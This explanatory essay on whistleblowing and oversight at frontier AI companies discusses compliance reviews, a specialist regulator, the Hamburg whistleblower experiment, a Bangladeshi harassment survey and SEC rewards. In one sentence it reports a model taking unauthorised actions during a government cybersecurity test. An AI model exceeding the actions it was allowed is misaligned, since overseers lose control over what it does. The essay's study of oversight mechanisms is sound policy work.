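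### Compliance reviews and confidential interviews

A compliance review checks only whether a company did what it promised in its safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outside firm could do this. The reviewer turns the framework into a list of specific requirements, compares each one with the company's internal records, and interviews staff about what happens in practice.

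Interviews matter because a form may show that somebody approved a test even though the person who ran it knows that nobody read the results. Employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems that they haven't told senior management. If the reviewer interviews everyone on a team separately, the company can't easily tell who raised the problem. Dana would only have to answer truthfully when the reviewer asked how many times the testers gave the model each question.

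Homewood and colleagues warn that staff censor themselves because they fear retaliation, expect that speaking up will change nothing, worry about their confidentiality agreements, or own shares that will be worth more if the launch goes ahead. They recommend private and credibly anonymous interviews, a clear statement of what staff may disclose, and strong protection for whistleblowers. In a small team, a reviewer could protect people better by using an interview as a lead and finding a document that shows the same thing, so the final report doesn't need to quote anyone.

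Vague promises are harder to check. If a framework says that the company "may" consult experts, the company complies whether or not it consults anyone. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such clauses with conditional ones that specify what triggers a consultation. A company can also comply fully with a framework that is too weak. If Dana's company promised only to run "a test for biological risks", the reviewer would have to report that it kept its promise.

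It isn't obvious who should do the review. The big accounting firms know how to check compliance and keep secrets, but have little experience with the most advanced AI. Evaluators such as METR have the opposite strengths. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two, though this would complicate contracts and make it less clear who is responsible for a mistake. The company also usually picks and pays the reviewer, who has an incentive to keep it as a client. Reviewers can be a security risk too. The paper describes an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data held by the bank Capital One.

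### A specialist government office

Every remedy so far requires the company's consent, except expert advice, which is given without access to the company's records. A law could give a government office the power to demand those records. The office would need its own engineers, secure computers and a duty to protect the identity of anyone who reports to it.

Suppose Dana sends such an office her report. The staff would first separate her claims and order the company to preserve the relevant logs. Within a day or two, they could check whether the model refused most of the questions. They would then ask the testers for their side, including any later test that Dana doesn't know about. If that didn't settle the dispute, the office could run the questions again on the company's own computers, using a version of the model that doesn't refuse and trying each question many times. The office would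 make no public accusation, and the model's answers about pathogens would stay in the building. Only the forecast would still be a matter of judgement, and officials would have better evidence for it than Dana had.

Parts of such an office already exist. Britain's AI Security Institute has technical staff who test advanced models, and in 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of its cybersecurity tests. But the institute relies on companies for access. The EU's AI Office has legal powers, though they may not extend to a model still in testing. California's Attorney General can receive Dana's report but has no specialist laboratory to send it to.

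A government would struggle to pay what AI companies pay, and many of the people it could hire would have worked for those companies or hope to. Their knowledge would soon go out of date if they stopped working with new models. Ministers could weaken the office by cutting its budget, or discourage it from reaching conclusions that embarrass an important company. An office that held several developers' secrets would be an obvious target for spies, so it should probably store as little as possible and do most of its testing on the companies' premises.

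Checking a claim could also take too long. The biosecurity group SecureBio reportedly took two months and asked more than 70 follow-up questions when it reviewed one section of an Anthropic risk report. No office could do that in the nine days before Dana's company releases its model. It could establish that the test was badly run, but somebody would then have to decide whether that was enough to delay the release.

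## Does an easier test bring more true reports or more false ones?

If investigators need weeks to check one technical report, a rule that encourages many false reports could leave them no time for the true ones. A stricter rule would discourage false reports, but it might also deter people who are right from reporting.

Official statistics can't show which effect is bigger, because nobody counts the misconduct that staff keep quiet about. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, report that the US Labor Department dismissed 56 per cent of the 27,921 whistleblower cases it decided between 2006 and 2016. A dismissal doesn't necessarily mean the employee was wrong about the employer. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by two senators that the department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under a 2002 law against corporate fraud, many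 because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company.

### A workplace game in Hamburg

In a laboratory, researchers can see the misconduct that nobody reports. Mechtenberg and colleagues had 648 people, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg, play a workplace game for money. Each person played 30 rounds under a single set of rules.

Every round put people into new groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party who made no decisions but could be harmed. A round went like this:

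1. The employer chose whether to break a rule that protected the third party. Breaking it earned the employer 50 points, minus a fine of 60 if the prosecutor found out. The third party lost 70 points, or 50 if the prosecutor caught the employer.
2. The employee decided whether to ask for an investigation if the employer broke the rule, and whether to ask for one if the employer didn't.
3. The prosecutor saw only whether the employee had reported, and decided whether to investigate. An investigation always revealed the truth.
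4. The employer could dismiss the employee, unless the employee was protected. Employees who stayed earned 40 points and those who lost their jobs earned nothing.

Half the employees earned their employer 80 points. The other half earned 30, while a replacement would earn 70. Employers therefore wanted to replace the less productive employees, who could keep their jobs by reporting something.

One set of rules protected nobody. "Belief-based" protection barred the employer from dismissing anyone who had reported, while "fact-based" protection applied only if the prosecutor investigated and found misconduct. Both names, and the misconduct figures for the fact-based rule, come from an earlier version of the paper, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017).

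| | No protection | Belief-based | Fact-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reports, productive employees | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| True reports, less productive employees | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| False reports, productive employees | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| False reports, less productive employees | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| Chance that a report was true | 71% | 58% | 76% |
| Reports that led to an investigation | 93% | 65% | 79% |
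| Misconduct by employers of productive staff | 42% | 56% | 46% |
| Misconduct by employers of less productive staff | 38% | 39% | 20% |

Averaged over both kinds of employee in the first four rows, belief-based protection raised the reporting rate from 70 to 93 per cent when there was misconduct and from about 19 to 60 per cent when there was none. The easier test therefore increased both true and false reporting, and false reporting rose more.

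Prosecutors responded by investigating fewer reports. As a result, 38 per cent of misconduct went undetected under belief-based protection, compared with 29 per cent under no protection. Misconduct didn't fall either, though five sessions under each of these two rules may have been too few to detect a moderate fall. The apparent rise among employers of productive staff could be chance.

The prosecutors' caution was partly rational. They lost 20 points for investigating an innocent employer, and catching a guilty one left them 10 points better off than missing the misconduct. By the break-even formula used earlier for staff, an investigation was worthwhile only if the chance of misconduct was above 20/30, or 67 per cent. After a report, that chance was 71 per cent under no protection but only 58 per cent under belief-based protection.

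This doesn't explain the fact-based results. Reports under that rule were true 76 per cent of the time, yet prosecutors investigated fewer of them than they did when there was no protection. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors underrate reports whenever protection exists. If regulators do the same, a law that protects more AI staff could also lead regulators to pay less attention to each of them.

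### The case for requiring facts, and why its authors softened it

In the 2017 version, Mechtenberg and colleagues concluded that fact-based protection led to better outcomes. Prosecutors missed misconduct or investigated an innocent employer 23 per cent of the time under that rule, 41 per cent under belief-based protection and 31 per cent with no protection.

The 2020 version says the fact-based rule is not meant as a policy recommendation. The prosecutor in the game learned the truth immediately, while a real employee may wait years for it. Heinisch, a German geriatric nurse, lost her job after truthfully reporting her employer. Several German courts refused to reverse the dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights sided with her. Few engineers would report a problem if they expected to spend years in court before learning whether they were protected.

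A compromise between the two rules protects an employee once the prosecutor decides the report is worth investigating. It worked badly in the game, where less productive employees still made false reports 72 per cent of the time and productive ones 27 per cent, presumably because they expected the prosecutor to investigate.

### What can students show about AI researchers?

Fifteen points were worth one euro, and the students were paid for only three of the 30 rounds. Losing a job therefore cost a student at most €2.67, while an AI engineer may lose hundreds of thousands of dollars in shares. The percentages in the table can't be applied to AI companies, but the direction of the effects might be the same, since people who fear dismissal have the same reasons to keep quiet or seek protection whether they could lose a little or a lot.

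Most AI researchers are also not about to be dismissed for poor work. Another version of the game fits them better. In it, the replacement was no more productive than the weaker employees, so employers had little reason to dismiss anyone. Without protection, employees reported only about half of the misconduct and almost never reported falsely. Belief-based protection raised true reports to between 92 and 95 per cent, and false ones to between 48 and 61 per cent. This time misconduct did fall among employers of the weaker staff, from 50 to 32 per cent. The original game probably fits better when an AI company is about to lay off staff.

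A larger difference is that the students who made false reports knew exactly what the employer had done, so they knew the reports were false. An American employee who knows that nothing is wrong doesn't have a reasonable belief, and wouldn't be protected if the employer could prove that the employee knew. The belief-based rule in the game had no such check, so it was looser than any of the laws it was supposed to represent.

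Lying was also unusually easy, because a false report cost the employee nothing and the instructions described it as asking the prosecutor to investigate. Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false reports in real workplaces, where a liar may lose friends or future jobs. Still, some students reported falsely with little to gain. Of 44 who played a productive employee with an honest employer under belief-based protection, 16 never made a false report and ten always did. Those ten disliked risk more than the 16 did, and seem to have reported to protect themselves against a dismissal that almost never happened.

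AI staff are much more likely than the students to be honestly unsure. Suppose Dana, the engineer with the badly run test, thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. If the law protected her only when the model proved dangerous, she would have an 80 per cent chance of being unprotected, even with a perfect investigation. The students who reported real misconduct did not face that risk, because they knew an investigation would prove them right.

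The 2017 version includes a situation slightly closer to Dana's, in which investigations missed three in ten cases of misconduct, so an employee could make a true report and still lose the job. True reporting fell only from 92 to 86 per cent among less productive employees and from 80 to 76 per cent among productive ones, and neither fall was statistically significant. This is mildly encouraging for fact-based protection, but Dana also has to worry that she is mistaken, whereas those employees only had to worry about mistakes by the prosecutor.

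### Why an investigator might ignore some reports

When a law doesn't protect employees well, investigators can protect them by being less predictable. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, analyse a case in which an investigator relies on an employee's report that can't be verified in advance, and the manager may retaliate after an investigation. If the investigator acts on every report and never acts without one, the manager can tell from an investigation who talked. Employees can foresee this, so they stop reporting, and the investigator learns nothing.

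Suppose an investigator oversees 100 teams, each with one engineer who knows enough to report a problem, and ten of those engineers report one. If the investigator visits only those ten teams, every manager will know whether their engineer reported.

Now suppose the investigator has an 80 per cent chance of visiting each team with a report and a 20 per cent chance of visiting each team without one. On average, that makes eight visits to teams with a report and 18 to the others. After a visit, a manager knows only that there is a 31 per cent chance (8 in 26) that the engineer reported. Managers who fired the engineer after every visit would lose 18 engineers who had kept quiet in order to punish eight who had reported. The threat of firing would also deter reporting less, because engineers who kept quiet could be fired too.

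This protection requires the investigator to ignore two reports and make 18 visits to teams that made no report. It is also weakest where staff most need it. A manager who knows that something is wrong may already think there is an even chance that the engineer will report it, and a visit raises that estimate to 80 per cent. If the investigator visited half of the teams that made no report, the estimate would rise only to about 62 per cent, but the investigator would need a much larger staff.

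Unpredictability doesn't protect people who report if their employer sees the report, as employers did in the main versions of the Hamburg game. At an AI company, it would work best if a regulator or outside evaluator already inspected test records at random, because an inspection prompted by a tip would then look like any other.

### A test in a Bangladeshi clothing company

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tried a related idea on real workers. With the management of a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh, they surveyed workers by phone about harassment by their supervisors. The survey covered 2,245 workers, according to a summary on the economics site VoxDev. They asked some workers directly. For others, the system recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said, so nobody could tell from the records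 who had really complained.

Reports of physical harassment rose by 290 per cent, from 1.5 per cent of workers to about 6 per cent. Reports of sexual harassment rose by 271 per cent, from 1.8 to about 7 per cent, and reports of threats rose by 45 per cent, from 9.9 to about 14 per cent. In a later account of the same study, González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues add that neither building rapport with workers nor leaving out which team they belonged to increased reporting. A record that couldn't incriminate anyone seems to have encouraged reporting more than a friendly conversation or a promise of anonymity did.

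The company can still work out how common harassment is. If the system turns a share *g* of all answers into complaints, and a share *y* of the recorded answers are complaints, the true share of complaints is (*y* − *g*) / (1 − *g*). With *g* at 20 per cent and *y* at 25 per cent, the true share is about 6 per cent.

Nobody checked whether each extra complaint was true, but the workers had little obvious reason to invent them, since a complaint brought them no money or job security. This is better evidence about real employees than the Hamburg game. An AI company could use the same method to ask all its staff whether they had seen anyone misreport a test. The method would help much less with Dana's report, because an official would need to know which test to investigate, and the details may identify her.

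### Thirty people who spoke up

Beri and Baker studied real whistleblowers instead in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026). They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, including intelligence and energy. For each case, they spent 90 minutes to three hours reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing, the report and its consequences.

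| What they recorded | Cases out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Had a moral motive | At least 26 |
| Had a grudge | At least 10 |
| Had a financial motive | 8 |
| Reported first inside the organisation | 15 |
| Made their last report to an outsider | At least 25 |
| Sought anonymity | 4 |
| Suffered retaliation | 17 to 20 |
| Harmed their career | 13 to 17 |
| Helped their career | 5 to 9 |

The ranges reflect cases in which the sources were unclear. At least a third of these whistleblowers had a grudge, which supports laws that ignore motive. The figure for moral motives is less informative than it looks, because a motive that almost everybody has can't explain why one colleague spoke up and another didn't. Beri and Baker found no case that clearly lacked a moral motive, even though they tried to correct for people's habit of describing themselves flatteringly.

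Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 13 of the 30, and at least 12 doubted that anyone would act on their report. That doubt deserves as much attention as the fear, because protecting an engineer's job does nothing to address it. The Hamburg prosecutors' behaviour suggests that such doubt can be correct.

The sample is seriously biased, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, because it contains only people who spoke up, succeeded and became well known. Like the public cases at AI companies, it leaves out problems that a manager quietly fixed, so it probably understates internal reporting and overstates retaliation. It also includes nobody who stayed silent, so the study can't show why some people speak up and others don't.

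It also offers little evidence about people who act on probable harm, because at least 27 of the 30 knew the general nature and extent of the wrongdoing. An AI researcher who fears what a model might do next year doesn't have that kind of knowledge.

### Do rewards attract false reports?

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties their information leads to. According to Beri and Baker, it received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid 47 people, or about one award for every 530 tips. Many of the unrewarded tips may have been true but too minor, too late or too hard to prove. Critics say that only 30 to 50 employees sort these tips, which would mean at least 500 each a year.

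Beri and Baker cite a review of laboratory studies which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. They want an AI whistleblower office to pay rewards too, and argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. Suppose breaking a safety rule saves a company $50 million, the fine is $200 million, and a company that breaks the rule has a 60 per cent chance of paying it. If innocent companies never pay, complying saves an expected $120 million in fines, more than the $50 million it costs. But if false tips give an innocent company a 40 per cent chance of being fined, complying saves an expected $40 million, and the company does better by breaking the rule.

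This is right about deterrence, but it leaves out the time investigators lose on false reports. The SEC can reject many tips quickly, but a team of specialists might need two months to reject a false claim about a biological-weapons test.

Another worry is that offering money might weaken people's moral motives for reporting. Beri and Baker describe the experimental evidence on this as conflicting. In a separate study, 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers who stood to receive a share of what the government recovered gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. That suggests people can still act on conscience when money is on offer, though those who might collect millions have a reason to emphasize conscience.

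FREE Policy Briefs uses American evidence to argue that protection without rewards may not produce enough reports. It cites a British chief executive who was fined £642,000, a small fraction of that year's pay, for trying to identify a whistleblower.

For AI staff in California, a reward on the SEC's model would be small. Even 30 per cent of SB 53's maximum fine would be $300,000, less than seven months of an Anthropic engineer's reported median pay. If the danger breaks no law, there would be no fine and so no reward. Beri and Baker suggest higher percentages for AI unless the fines are large.

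Large fines can also make reports less informative. In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2019) model a boss who might abuse several subordinates, each of whom is more willing to report if others will too. When the punishment is heavy, a boss who has abused one person has a strong reason not to abuse the others. A real victim then expects nobody else to report and may keep quiet, while somebody with a false accusation can hope that a real victim will back it up. In the extreme, reports give almost no information about what happened. This is less likely when several engineers have read the same test logs, because someone with a true report can expect colleagues to have seen the same thing.

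### People who are honestly unsure

Fear of retaliation discouraged true reports in the Hamburg game, the Bangladeshi survey and the 30 cases. Only the game measured false reports directly, and it measured deliberate lies rather than honest mistakes, so the three sources can't be compared on false reports.

None of these studies measures how a legal threshold changes what people report when their evidence of a serious danger is weak or disputed, as it usually is for AI staff. An easier test might bring more reports from people like Dana, whose doubts are worth checking, or more from people who have misread a graph.

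Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. They could give a few hundred experienced model evaluators the logs from tests of several models, without revealing which models later turned out to be dangerous. Each evaluator would decide which models to report. One group would lose money for any report that proved wrong, another only for reports that independent reviewers judged unreasonable, and a third only for reports the evaluators didn't believe themselves. Comparing the groups would show how many true and false reports each rule produced.

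Surveys of AI staff are useful for finding out whether people know about their company's reporting channel and trust it. The results depend heavily on who answers. A whistleblower support group that recruits through its own contacts will probably hear from the most worried staff, and a company that surveys its own employees may hear mostly from people who trust it. Even a representative survey would record only what people expect to do, and someone who says they would report a 20 per cent risk may be less willing to do so a month before their shares vest.
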